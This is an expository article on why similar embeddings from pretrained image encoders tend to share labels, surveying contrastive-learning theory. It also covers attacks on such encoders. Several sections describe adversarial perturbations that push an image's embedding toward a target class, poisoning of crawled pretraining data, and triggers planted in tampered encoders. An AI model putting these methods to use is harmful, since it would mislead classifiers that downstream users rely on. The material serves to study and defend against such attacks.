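# Why embedding similarity predicts shared labels, and how attacks on pretrained encoders exploit it

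## Pretrained encoders, embeddings and the classifiers built on them

A pretrained encoder is an already trained neural network that people reuse for new tasks. It turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's embedding. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large encoder from Meta that has 7 billion adjustable weights and turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers. No single number has an agreed meaning, and the useful information lies in how embeddings compare with one another. Two photographs with similar embeddings usually show the same kind of thing and usually get the same label, even in classification problems that the encoder's developers never considered.

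Someone who wants software that distinguishes cats from dogs can therefore skip most of the work by downloading an encoder, running some labelled pet photographs through it, and fitting a small classifier to the embeddings. Distinguishing cats from dogs is called the downstream task, and the small classifier is its head.

An attacker can exploit the same regularity. Suppose the attacker wants the software to label a photograph of a cat (the chosen image) as "dog" (the target class). If the attacker can make the cat photograph's embedding close to that of a dog photograph (the reference image), the head will probably output "dog", even though the attacker has never seen the head.

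Many systems depend on a small number of encoders. Patel and Balestriero (2025) write in *Task Priors* that the most popular models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face can get over 100 million downloads a month. They also write that one released model can serve millions of downstream tasks, though that figure is a guess. Encoders are also used as components of larger systems. *RADIO1D* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL among several vision-language models that use Google's SigLIP 2 encoder to process images.

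### How pretraining sets the weights

In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict labels that people have given to every image. Many of the early encoders were trained on ImageNet, a large hand-labelled collection, and Google later trained on JFT, a private set of 300 million labelled images. After training, the developer removes the last layer, which outputs label scores, so that the network outputs the vector that used to feed into that layer.

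Image-text pretraining replaces labels with the captions that accompany images on the web. Siméoni and colleagues call it weakly supervised because captions are easy to collect but unreliable as labels. CLIP, the best-known example, consists of an image network and a text network. Training makes the vectors for an image and its own caption similar, and the vectors for an image and another image's caption dissimilar. SigLIP 2 was trained this way, processing more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

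Self-supervised pretraining uses only images, so the training task has to be built from them. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes the steps of SimCLR, a standard method. The developer takes a batch of, say, 256 images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, flipping or removing colour, which gives 512 views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. For one crop of the cat photograph, the method computes the similarity between that crop and each of the other 511 views, divides each similarity by a constant (the temperature) and exponentiates the result. The loss is minus the logarithm of the share of the total that belongs to the other view of the same photograph, and training changes the weights to reduce this loss.

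Nothing in this procedure mentions cats. Worse, if the batch happens to hold a photograph of a second cat, the two cats count as a negative pair and the loss pushes them apart. It is not obvious that cats should nonetheless end up nearer to each other than to dogs, and the proofs in the next section are attempts to say why they do. (Other self-supervised methods drop the pushing apart, or make the network fill in hidden regions of an image.)

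SimCLR computes its loss on the output of the projection head, a small extra network stacked on the encoder and unrelated to a downstream head. Users normally discard the projection head and use the encoder's output instead. This matters for reading the theory because training directly optimises similarity between projection head outputs, while users rely on similarity between encoder outputs.

### Similarity and distance

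The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in an embedding leaves it unchanged.

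Many methods go further and rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. Cosine and inner product are then the same number, and ordinary straight-line distance carries the same information. Expanding the square gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 sim(u, v)

If the cat photograph and another photograph have similarity 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the distance is about 0.63. The angle between them is about 37 degrees. At similarity 0 the distance is about 1.41, and the maximum distance is 2. Ranking images by descending similarity or by ascending distance gives the same order.

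The conversion fails for embeddings that keep their original lengths. Two vectors of lengths 10 and 12 that point the same way have similarity 1 but are a distance of 2 apart. This matters when comparing attack papers, because some use cosines and others use raw distances. An attacker who reduces the distance to zero also gets similarity 1, but a small nonzero distance is hard to interpret without knowing the vectors' lengths.

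### Building the classifier

The simplest head, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, has no weights to train. It classifies a new photograph by finding the k labelled photographs with the most similar embeddings and taking a vote. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a common setup, with cosine similarity, an unweighted majority vote and k of 10 or 20. Other papers weight the votes. In *Masked Swingers* (2026), the vote of a neighbour with similarity s has weight exp(s/T), where the constant T sets how much closeness matters.

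The choice of T can decide the label. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a new photograph are a cat at similarity 0.8 and two dogs at 0.7. An unweighted vote returns "dog". With T = 0.07, the cat's vote has about 4.2 times the weight of one dog's vote, so the label is "cat". With T = 0.5, it has only 1.2 times the weight, so the label is "dog" again. *Masked Swingers* tunes k and T on the same images that it uses for evaluation. It does this for every encoder, so comparisons between encoders stay reasonable, but the accuracies themselves will be slightly too high.

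A linear head keeps one list of weights per class. It multiplies the embedding by each list, sums the products, and outputs the class with the highest total. With two classes and a 4,096-number embedding, the head has 8,192 weights, compared with 7 billion in the encoder. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, define linear probing, the standard test of an encoder, as logistic regression on its features with the encoder frozen. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define a more idealised measure, linear probe error, as the probability that the best possible linear head predicts the wrong class. That head may be impossible to find from a few hundred labelled photographs.

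A two-class linear head separates classes with a single flat cut. In ordinary flat space, no such cut can separate a cluster of cats from dogs that surround it. On a sphere, however, a tight cluster occupies a cap, and *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) points out that one flat cut can slice off a cap. The classifier's success then depends on whether the cats form a tight cluster.

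Instead of freezing the encoder, a user can fine-tune it, which means training its weights further on the task's labels. This shifts every embedding and makes the user's encoder somewhat different from the one everybody else downloaded.

Even a frozen encoder can give several different embeddings of the same image, depending on which of its outputs are used. Many current encoders divide the image into small patches and output a vector for each patch, plus one more, the CLS token, meant to summarise the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues train their linear heads on the CLS token. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* joins the CLS tokens of the last four layers for its smaller model, and for a larger one joins the CLS token to the average of the patch vectors. Two images can be close in one of these embeddings and less close in another.

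### Label agreement and prediction agreement

The central claim can now take an exact form. Fix a downstream task, that is, a supply of natural images and a true label y(x) for each image x. Draw two images x and x′ independently from the supply, and let s be the similarity of their embeddings. The claim is that

P[ y(x) = y(x′) | similarity = s ]

rises as s rises. When the two true labels match, the images have label agreement.

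This is true on average over pairs, so a particular cat can still be closer to a particular dog than to most other cats. It also doesn't determine how likely two images are to share a label, which depends on the task. With r equally common classes, two random images share a label with probability 1/r, which is one half for cats and dogs and one in a thousand for a thousand classes. A similarity of 0.6 might be strong evidence of a shared label in one task and very weak evidence in another.

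Embedding similarity cannot predict shared labels for every possible task. An encoder assigns a single similarity to a photo of a cat and a photo of a terrier on the same sofa, but the photos have different labels in a "cat or dog" task and the same label in an "indoors or outdoors" task. If labels were assigned by coin toss, no encoder would help predict them. The claim therefore covers only the tasks people actually set, which is a vague category.

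Patel and Balestriero address the vagueness by assigning probabilities to tasks. They describe a task by its label graph, in which a line joins two images if they share a class. They give each possible line the probability σ(K/T), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, K is the similarity of the two images, centred so that an average pair scores zero, and T is again a constant. With T = 0.1, a centred similarity of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.88, and −0.2 gives 0.12.

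The formula is an assumption about which tasks are likely, so it is not evidence that similarity predicts labels. It is also a poor estimate of the actual probability of a shared label. It gives an average pair a probability of one half, which is about right for two balanced classes but far too high for a thousand. The formula also treats pairs as independent, but real labels are not, because if A shares a class with B, and B with C, then A shares one with C. Patel and Balestriero add that restriction separately when they want labellings a classifier could learn.

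Two images have prediction agreement when a head outputs the same label for both, whether or not the label is true. A head receives only the embedding, so two images with identical embeddings must get identical predictions from every possible head. This requires no assumption about the natural world.

The attack lives in the gap between the two. Suppose somebody alters the cat photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until its embedding equals the terrier's. Prediction agreement is now guaranteed, while label agreement is absent, because the photograph still shows a cat. The central claim survives this unharmed, since it was about images drawn from the task's natural supply and the altered photograph did not come from there. But the head was built on the assumption that what arrives will be natural, and it has no way of checking. (If the embeddings are merely close, the outcome depends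 on where the head's boundary runs, which is a question for later.)

An attack can also fail even when its input gets the same prediction as the reference image. If the head mistakes the terrier for a cat, an input whose embedding matches the terrier's exactly will be classified as "cat" too.

### Two ways to move an embedding

An embedding depends on the image and on the encoder's weights, so an attacker can tamper with either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US standards institute NIST, calls altering the input "evasion" and tampering with the training data "poisoning". According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy classifies attackers by their goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of the learning process. Both attacks here aim to have the cat classified as "dog", but the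 attacker's access and knowledge differ a good deal between them.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, study an attacker who changes the image. This attacker downloads the same public encoder E that the victim uses and picks a reference image x_t, which they call the threat image. The task is then to find a small change δ to the chosen image x such that

‖E(x_t) − E(x + δ)‖ ≤ η, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

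The bound η is the maximum distance allowed between the two embeddings, and ε limits how much the picture may change. In one common version of this limit, no colour value may change by more than ε. The attacker has no access to the downstream task, including the head and its training photographs. With the encoder's weights, however, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the embedding and adjust the pixels accordingly.

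The attacker needs some knowledge of the victim's system, so "no access to the task" is a slight overstatement. They have to know or guess which encoder the victim uses, and they have to know that "dog" is one of the possible labels, because a terrier image wouldn't help against a classifier for tumour slides. If the victim fine-tunes the encoder or chooses a different embedding vector, the attacker's copy will also be slightly wrong. Lei and colleagues therefore aim for altered images that still work after fine-tuning.

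Liu and colleagues study an attacker who changes the encoder but not the cat photograph. Developers use automatic crawlers to collect pretraining images from the web, so the attacker publishes a limited number of doctored images where a crawler will find them. The attacker has some reference images of dogs but does not know the rest of the pretraining data, the network's architecture or its loss function. The attacker must act before pretraining and must already have the cat photograph, because the doctored images have to contain it.

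An attacker with more control, such as one who runs the pretraining or republishes a tampered copy of a popular encoder, can instead plant a trigger, which is a pattern that gives any image carrying it an embedding close to the reference image's. The chosen image can then be one that nobody had seen at the time of the tampering, but someone has to add the pattern to it.

These attackers all want to optimise the head's output but can't compute it, so they optimise a substitute. Liu and colleagues seek a high average cosine similarity between the chosen image and the reference images, and Lei and colleagues seek a small distance to a single reference image. How well the substitute works depends on how reliably a head trained by someone else classifies a dog-like embedding as "dog".

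## Proofs that training places images of the same class close together

SimCLR's loss pushes different cat photographs apart, so a proof that they end up close together needs an assumption that connects crops to classes. The first proofs used a strong assumption, and later ones have weakened it. Each weaker assumption is closer to real training but makes the guarantee harder to check on real photographs.

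### Positive pairs from independent draws

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that images come from hidden ("latent") classes such as cat, dog and tree. Each class is a probability distribution over images. Classes may overlap, so a photograph of a dog beside a tree can come from "dog" or from "tree". A positive pair is two images drawn independently from one randomly chosen class. A negative image is drawn from a class chosen at random, independently of the first. Downstream tasks use the same classes.

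A positive pair is then two unrelated photographs of cats, which makes the proof short. Write f(x) for the embedding of an image x. For x, its partner x⁺ and a negative image x⁻, let

v = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻)

Training minimises the average of a loss such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v). The hinge loss is convex, and for a convex function, averaging the inputs first never gives a larger result than averaging the outputs (Jensen's inequality). So replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the average embeddings of their classes cannot increase the average loss. The resulting loss is that of the mean classifier, a linear head that scores an image by its inner product with each class's average embedding.

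Sometimes the negative image happens to come from the same class as x. The two class averages are then equal, v is 0 and the hinge loss is exactly 1. If this happens with probability τ, then

contrastive loss ≥ (1 − τ) × (mean classifier's loss) + τ

or, rearranged,

mean classifier's loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ) / (1 − τ)

With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.28 guarantees a mean-classifier loss of at most 0.2, averaged over all two-class tasks built from the ten classes. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so the average error rate is also at most 20%.

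The inner product of an image's embedding with the average cat embedding equals the average of its inner products with all the cat embeddings. So if the mean classifier correctly labels a cat, that cat is on average more similar to cats than to dogs. This is close to the central claim that embedding similarity predicts shared labels.

The guarantee holds only if training reaches a low loss, which same-class negatives make harder. The contrastive loss cannot fall below τ, and Arora and colleagues show that the amount by which it exceeds τ depends on how widely each class's embeddings spread. They also find that adding too many negative images can make the embeddings worse, and they give a counterexample in which training selects an encoder far from the best available.

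The bigger problem is the independence assumption. Two crops of one photograph share the same cat, sofa and light, so they are not independent even when we know the animal is a cat. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the latent classes finer, for example a specific type of car instead of "car". Finer classes help with the object but not with the shared background. If we keep refining until the crops are independent, we may end up with one class per photograph, and the theorem would only cover tasks of telling photographs apart. HaoChen and colleagues similarly object that the only variable they know of that makes the two crops independent is the photograph itself.

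### Chains of overlapping views

HaoChen and colleagues drop independence and use overlap between the views of different photographs instead. They imagine a graph, the augmentation graph, whose points are all possible views of all natural images. The weight w(x, x′) between two views is the probability that a random photograph, cropped and recoloured twice, produces x and x′. (Unlike the label graph, this graph contains no labels.)

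The edge between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight of essentially zero. The same is true of crops of two very different French bulldogs, but a chain of other bulldogs can connect them, with each neighbouring pair similar enough to produce a common view. This requires the graph to cover the whole population of natural images. Two photographs in an actual training set almost never share a view, so a graph built only from that set would have almost no edges between different photographs.

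Their spectral contrastive loss is

L(f) = −2 E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ]

where E is an average, x and x⁺ are a positive pair, and x and x⁻ are independent views. The first part falls as positive pairs become more similar, and the squared part keeps independent views near right angles.

The loss has this form because minimising it is a known matrix problem. Let w_x be the total probability of view x, and let the normalised matrix have entries w(x, x′)/√(w_x w_x′). The sum of squared differences between these entries and √(w_x w_x′) f(x)·f(x′) equals L(f) plus a constant. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the best approximation to the matrix that k-dimensional embeddings allow, which, by a classical theorem, uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Spectral clustering, an older method of finding groups in a graph, uses eigenvectors in the same way.

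The guarantee needs two assumptions about the graph:

- **Few clusters.** The conductance of a set of views is the probability that a positive pair leaves the set, given that one of its views lies inside. However one divides all the views into m + 1 groups, at least one group has conductance ρ or more. The graph therefore has at most m tight clusters.
- **Few edges across classes.** Somebody who sees a single view can recover the photograph's label with an error rate of at most α.

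HaoChen and colleagues also assume that the encoder's architecture can represent a minimiser of the loss. If the embedding has more than 2m dimensions (and at least twice as many as there are labels), they prove that

linear probe error ≤ Õ(α / ρ²)

where Õ hides constants and logarithms of the dimension. Ignoring those factors, α of one in a million and ρ of 0.01 would give a bound of 1%. The authors expect α to be exponentially small, because cropping almost never turns a husky and a Birman cat into the same picture, and they expect ρ to be much larger. They back this up with idealised data in which each class is a smooth curved surface and the augmentation adds a little noise, so it remains an expectation for photographs.

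One label can cover several clusters. If terriers, spaniels and Siamese cats each form a cluster, the same embedding supports both a breed task and a "cat or dog" task. This partly explains how one encoder can serve tasks that its developers never considered. The paper also shows that the number of labelled images a user needs depends on the embedding's dimension and the number of classes, and not on the complexity of the encoder.

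### The positive-pair kernel

Few developers use the spectral loss. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, connect it to the more common ones through the positive-pair kernel

K₊(a, b) = p₊(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) )

Here p₊(a, b) is the probability of drawing views a and b as a positive pair, and p(a) p(b) is the probability of drawing them independently. A kernel of 3 means the two views are three times as likely to be drawn together from one photograph as to be drawn independently.

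They show that SimCLR's loss, a logistic loss and the spectral loss all have this kernel as their minimum, if the similarity function can take any form. For the spectral loss, the similarity in question is the inner product f(a)·f(b). For the other two it is exp(f(a)·f(b)/T), where T is the temperature. The SimCLR case is easy to see. The loss is lowest when the network assigns correct probabilities to the candidates for the other half of a pair, and the probability that candidate b belongs with a is proportional to K₊(a, b). SimCLR only fixes the kernel up to a constant factor, which can differ between disconnected parts of the graph. Within one connected part, a perfectly trained SimCLR network would therefore satisfy

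cosine similarity = T log K₊ + constant

Real embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole kernel, so we need to know which part of it matters for labels. Johnson and colleagues consider a random walk over views. Each step picks a photograph that could have produced the current view, then draws another view from that photograph. An eigenfunction of the walk is a function whose average value after one step is λ times its current value, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Eigenfunctions with λ near 1 barely change between the two views in a positive pair.

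Any labelling g, such as 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions with some weights c₁, c₂ and so on. For a positive pair (a, b),

E[ (g(a) − g(b))² ] = Σ (2 − 2λᵢ) cᵢ²

Expanding the square in E[(g(a) − g(b))²] gives 2E[g(a)²] − 2E[g(a)g(b)]. The first term equals 2Σcᵢ². The subtracted term equals 2Σλᵢcᵢ², because one step of the walk multiplies each component by its λ. When g only takes the values 0 and 1, E[(g(a) − g(b))²] is the share of positive pairs whose labels differ, or the disagreement rate d.

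A guarantee for linear heads now takes two more steps. Suppose the embedding holds the k eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. A linear head can reproduce those components of g and misses the others. Each missed component adds at least 2(1 − λₖ₊₁)cᵢ² to d, so the head's mean squared error is at most d / (2(1 − λₖ₊₁)). If the head answers "cat" whenever its output exceeds one half, it errs only where the squared error is at least a quarter. Multiplying by four gives

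error rate ≤ 2d / (1 − λₖ₊₁)

HaoChen and colleagues take essentially this route, with α in place of d, and then use a result called Cheeger's inequality to replace 1 − λₖ₊₁ with a multiple of ρ². (They also show that combining the predictions for a photograph's views doesn't spoil the result.)

Johnson and colleagues prove that no other k-dimensional embedding has a lower worst-case squared error over all target functions with a given disagreement between positive pairs. They then trained encoders on two artificial problems for which they could calculate K₊ exactly: overlapping rectangles on a grid, and handwritten digits with most pixels removed. They recovered many of the right eigenfunctions, but only after processing the trained similarities with kernel PCA, which ordinary users of an encoder skip. Accuracy fell when the augmentations were weak and when they restricted the network's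 output in ways that standard SimCLR does. Their optimality result assumes that the downstream task has the same distribution of views as pretraining, and it covers only linear heads, not fine-tuning or nearest-neighbour voting.

### A worked example

Let A and B be views of cats and C and D views of dogs, all equally common. If one half of a positive pair is A, the other half is A or B with probability 0.45 each, and C or D with probability 0.05 each. The same pattern holds for the other views. (A crop tight enough to show only fur could come from either animal.)

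The probability of drawing A and then B as a positive pair is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, and for independent draws it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The kernel is the ratio, 1.8. For A and C it is 0.0125 / 0.0625 = 0.2. The eigenfunctions, written as values on A, B, C and D, are:

| Eigenfunction | λ | Why |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | a constant never changes |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.8 | from a cat, the next value averages 0.9 − 0.1 |
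| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | A and B are equally likely next |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | C and D are equally likely next |

The labelling "1 for cats, 0 for dogs" is half the constant function plus half of (1, 1, −1, −1). The constant adds nothing to the disagreement rate, and (1, 1, −1, −1) adds (2 − 1.6) × 0.25 = 0.1. A direct count gives the same rate, since a cat view has a dog partner with probability 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

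Two dimensions are enough to reproduce the kernel. With both cat views at (1, 0.894) and both dog views at (1, −0.894), the inner products are 1.8 within a class and 0.2 across classes. A head that classifies by the sign of the second coordinate makes no errors, so the bound above, which allows an error rate of up to 20%, is loose here.

The SimCLR formula gives the same grouping on a sphere. The two cat views coincide, and the cosine between a cat and a dog is 1 − T log 9, which is about −0.10 at T = 0.5 and about 0.78 at T = 0.1. Both encoders separate the classes perfectly, so a cosine of 0.78 can indicate different classes in one encoder but not in another.

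If the task is instead to predict whether a photo was taken indoors, and A and C were taken indoors and B and D outdoors, half of all positive pairs disagree on the label. No head can solve this task, because A and B have the same embedding but different labels. The proofs' guarantees are therefore stronger for tasks whose labels stay the same when an image is cropped or recoloured.

The four-view example has no chains, because any cat view in it can pair with any other. A chain appears with three cat views, X, Y and Z, in a row. X pairs with itself with probability 0.75 and with Y with probability 0.25, and Z does the same. Y pairs with itself with probability 0.5 and with X and Z with probability 0.25 each. Three dog views in another row follow the same pattern and never pair with cats. X and Z are never a positive pair, so their kernel is 0, the same as between X and any dog view.

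A two-dimensional encoder that minimises the spectral loss keeps only the eigenfunctions with λ = 1, which are constant along each row. The inner product of X and Z is then 2, and that of X and a dog is 0. The two cats X and Z are similar because they are linked through Y, even though training never paired them. But a four-dimensional encoder also keeps functions that vary along a row, and the inner product of X and Z drops to −0.25, below that of a cat and a dog. A linear head still separates the classes perfectly, because the encoder retains the functions that are constant along each row. So a low linear probe error doesn't guarantee that every pair of same-class images is similar, and adding dimensions can make some of these pairs less similar without raising the error.

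### Pretraining on class labels

Encoders pretrained on ImageNet or JFT are trained with labels, which explains their clustering more directly. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2023) study supervised contrastive training, which treats any two images with the same label as a positive pair. Their graph connects each image to all others of its class and to none outside it. With r equally common classes, the kernel is r for two images of the same class and 0 for images of different classes. Its eigenvalue 1 occurs r times, and all its other eigenvalues are 0. An encoder with at least r dimensions that minimises the spectral loss therefore gives all images of a class the same embedding, at right angles to the embeddings of every other class.

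Wrong labels weaken this structure without reversing it. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels are wrong at random. Two images of the same class then carry the same label with probability 0.38, and two images of different classes with probability 0.07. In the idealised graph, the eigenvalue of the functions that separate classes falls from 1 to 0.31, but the functions stay the same. Wrong labels do more harm in actual training. Cui and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 60% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Supervised contrastive training gave better embeddings than SimCLR when few labels were wrong, and worse ones when many were. Combining the two losses was hardly better than using whichever one worked best alone.

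Most supervised encoders, however, are trained by ordinary classification, without positive pairs. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had fitted the training labels, and found a similar pattern in the embeddings that feed into the last layer. Within each class, the embeddings moved towards their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(r − 1) between any two for r classes. The last layer's weights lined up with the class averages, so the network in effect picked the class whose average was nearest. They call this neural collapse.

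Collapse on the training classes doesn't by itself help with a class the network never saw. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, address this with a ratio that compares the spread of two classes to the distance between them:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Var is the mean squared distance of a class's embeddings from their average μ. They argue, with bounds and experiments, that a small V on the training classes carries over to new images and to new classes, provided the network trained on many classes and the new classes come from the same broad pool as the training classes. The assumption of a shared pool is plausible for a new breed of dog but doubtful for tumour slides.

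When V is small, images of the same class are on average much closer together than images of different classes. Suppose both variances are 1 and the class averages are 10 apart, so V is 0.01. The mean squared distance is then 2 between two images of the same class and 102 between two images of different classes. A head that picks the nearest class average can misclassify an image only if it lies at least 5 from its own class's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/25 of images, or 4%, lie that far away. In general, the error rate for two balanced classes is at most 4V.

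Complete collapse would also destroy information. If every image of a dog had the same embedding, no classifier head could separate terriers from spaniels. An encoder trained on coarse labels is useful for finer tasks only to the extent that its classes have not collapsed.

### Low loss without good embeddings

The bound 2d / (1 − λₖ₊₁) is too large to be useful if λₖ₊₁ is close to 1. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is roughly true in practice.

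If no two photographs share a view, the random walk never leaves the photograph it started from, and the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for every photograph. In the four-view example, each view would pair only with itself, and all four eigenvalues would be 1. A two-dimensional encoder that groups A with B and C with D would then have the same loss as one that groups A with C and B with D, so the loss would not favour grouping the cats together.

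Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version. Take N equally likely photographs, half of each class, with no shared views, and an embedding dimension k much smaller than N. For any encoder, there is another whose loss is no higher and whose best linear head has an error rate of at least

1/2 − O( √(k log N / N) )

The proof shuffles which photograph gets which embeddings. Views of the same photograph still sit close together and apart from views of other photographs, so the loss gets no worse, but the classes end up mixed. Any guarantee based only on the loss, the dimension and the augmentations therefore can't rule out nearly random guessing. If real encoders do better, that must be partly because of their inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training algorithm to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

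They illustrate this with strings of +1s and −1s whose label depends on a few entries at the start. The augmentation multiplies all the other entries by a random factor between 0 and 1. Since the signs don't change, anyone can recover the original string from a view, so no two strings share a view.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be perfect | 4.939 | 100% |
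| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss but is much more accurate than both neural networks. Weight decay, a routine setting that keeps weights small, raises accuracy by 15 points while barely changing the loss.

The results on photographs are similar. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to CIFAR-10 images and their views, so that no two images could share a view. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a low contrastive loss, but their accuracy on the ten classes was close to random guessing. A ResNet-18, an older convolutional design, had a higher loss but classified well. Even with SimCLR's normal augmentations and no added pixels, they could make a ResNet reach a low loss with poor accuracy by altering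 its training and slightly changing its architecture.

To find out how close ordinary augmentations come to having no overlap, they trained a network to match each view to its source among the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in its class. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. By their analysis, a 0.5% error rate limits 1 − λₖ₊₁ to about 0.01 when k is small compared with the number of images. At 0.01, the bound would be 200d, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would require fewer than one positive pair in 2,000 to disagree.

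This last test is weaker than it looks, because HaoChen and colleagues' theorem concerns the population of all natural images, and they had already said that the graph of a finite training set is nearly empty. Identifying the source among 5,000 images is much easier than among all the photographs that could exist, many of which are near-duplicates. Nobody can run the test on that population, so the real overlap remains unknown. The added-pixel results and the sabotaged ResNet don't depend on this point, and they are enough to show that a low loss alone does not explain good embeddings.

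Later theoretical work has mostly accepted the objection. Johnson and colleagues note that augmentations with little overlap produce many eigenvalues near 1, and that their own trained encoders stopped matching the kernel under these conditions. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) concedes that the same problem remains in its model of the data. If labels can depend on the hidden features in any way, there will be some labelling that no linear head can predict, so the analysis has to restrict this dependence.

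Saunshi and colleagues partly solve this problem by deriving a bound that takes the encoder's architecture into account, for encoders that are linear in a fixed set of features. In a version of the string example where one entry decides the label, the error rate is at most 32 times the number of protected entries times the excess loss (the gap between the encoder's loss and the lowest that a linear encoder can reach). The bound explains why the linear encoder succeeds despite its high loss. It doesn't extend to a ResNet or a transformer, whose features change during training.

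In *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any encoder and has no term for the complexity of its architecture. The bound depends on how well the encoder captures the leading eigenfunctions and on a quantity κ, which they call augmentation complexity. For every image x, the average of p(a|x)/p(a) over the views a of x is at most κ². This ratio measures how many times more likely a view is to come from x than from a random image.

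If N equally likely photographs share no views, that ratio is N for every view, so κ² is at least N and the guarantee becomes very weak. The proof still needs an assumption, but now about the augmentation instead of the architecture. Stronger augmentations lower κ, but in the paper's masking experiments, overly strong ones made the encoder fit even its training labels poorly, and a moderate strength gave the best test results.

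The theorems give conditions under which same-class images must cluster. No one has yet proved why training so often produces a good solution when useless ones with the same loss exist.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Every bound so far is an average over natural images and their views. A fifth view E in the four-view example could be a cat photograph whose pixels an attacker has altered slightly. No natural photograph produces E, so p(E) is 0 and the kernel between E and any other view is 0/0. An encoder could give E the same embedding as the dog view C without changing its contrastive loss, eigenvalues, disagreement rate or error rate. The trained weights still assign E an embedding, but none of these theorems constrain where it lies.

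An attacker can also benefit from the averaging without altering any pixels. An error rate of 1% is excellent for classifying ordinary photographs, but it still means that about one in a hundred natural images is misclassified, and an attacker can choose to submit one of those.

Tampering with the pretraining data, by contrast, changes the distribution over which the averages are taken. If an attacker plants positive pairs that match the cat photograph with photographs of dogs, K₊ between them rises, so, according to the proofs, training should bring their embeddings together.

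## Measuring how well similarity forecasts shared labels

The proofs give conditions under which similar images share a label, but we have to measure how strong the tendency is in a real encoder. Any measurement needs a task, and an encoder also has to work on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The Task Priors framework tries to cover all possible tasks at once by treating the task as random.

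### What a linear head needs from the embeddings

Patel and Balestriero begin with a linear head fitted by least squares to N labelled images. Each column of a matrix F is one image's embedding minus the average embedding. The label matrix Y has a row for each class and a column for each image, with a 1 in the row of the image's class and 0 elsewhere. Least squares fitting sets the head's weights W and a constant for each class so that WF plus the constants is as close as possible to Y.

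Each row of WF is a weighted sum of the rows of F, so the best the head can do is project the labels onto the space that those rows span. Let P be the N × N matrix that performs this projection. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the squared length of the centred labels minus the squared length of their projection, which gives

lowest loss = c − (1/N) Σ Pᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

Here Gᵢⱼ is 1 if images i and j share a label and 0 if they don't, so G is the label graph written as a matrix. The constant c depends only on the labels. The sum, known as kernel alignment, adds up P over all pairs of images with the same label. The loss therefore depends on the embeddings only through P and on the task only through G, regardless of what the classes are.

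Unlike the cosine, P depends only on the space that the rows of F span. Stretching the embeddings in one direction therefore leaves P unchanged but can completely change the cosines. So although P looks like a measure of similarity, an accurate linear head doesn't prove that similar images share labels.

Suppose four photographs show an indoor cat, an outdoor cat, an indoor dog and an outdoor dog, and each has a two-number embedding. The first number is 10 indoors and −10 outdoors, and the second is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The indoor cat has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the indoor dog and −0.98 with the outdoor cat. Each cat's nearest neighbour is a dog, so predicting "cat or dog" from the nearest neighbour gives the wrong label for both cats. A linear head that uses only the second number makes no errors.

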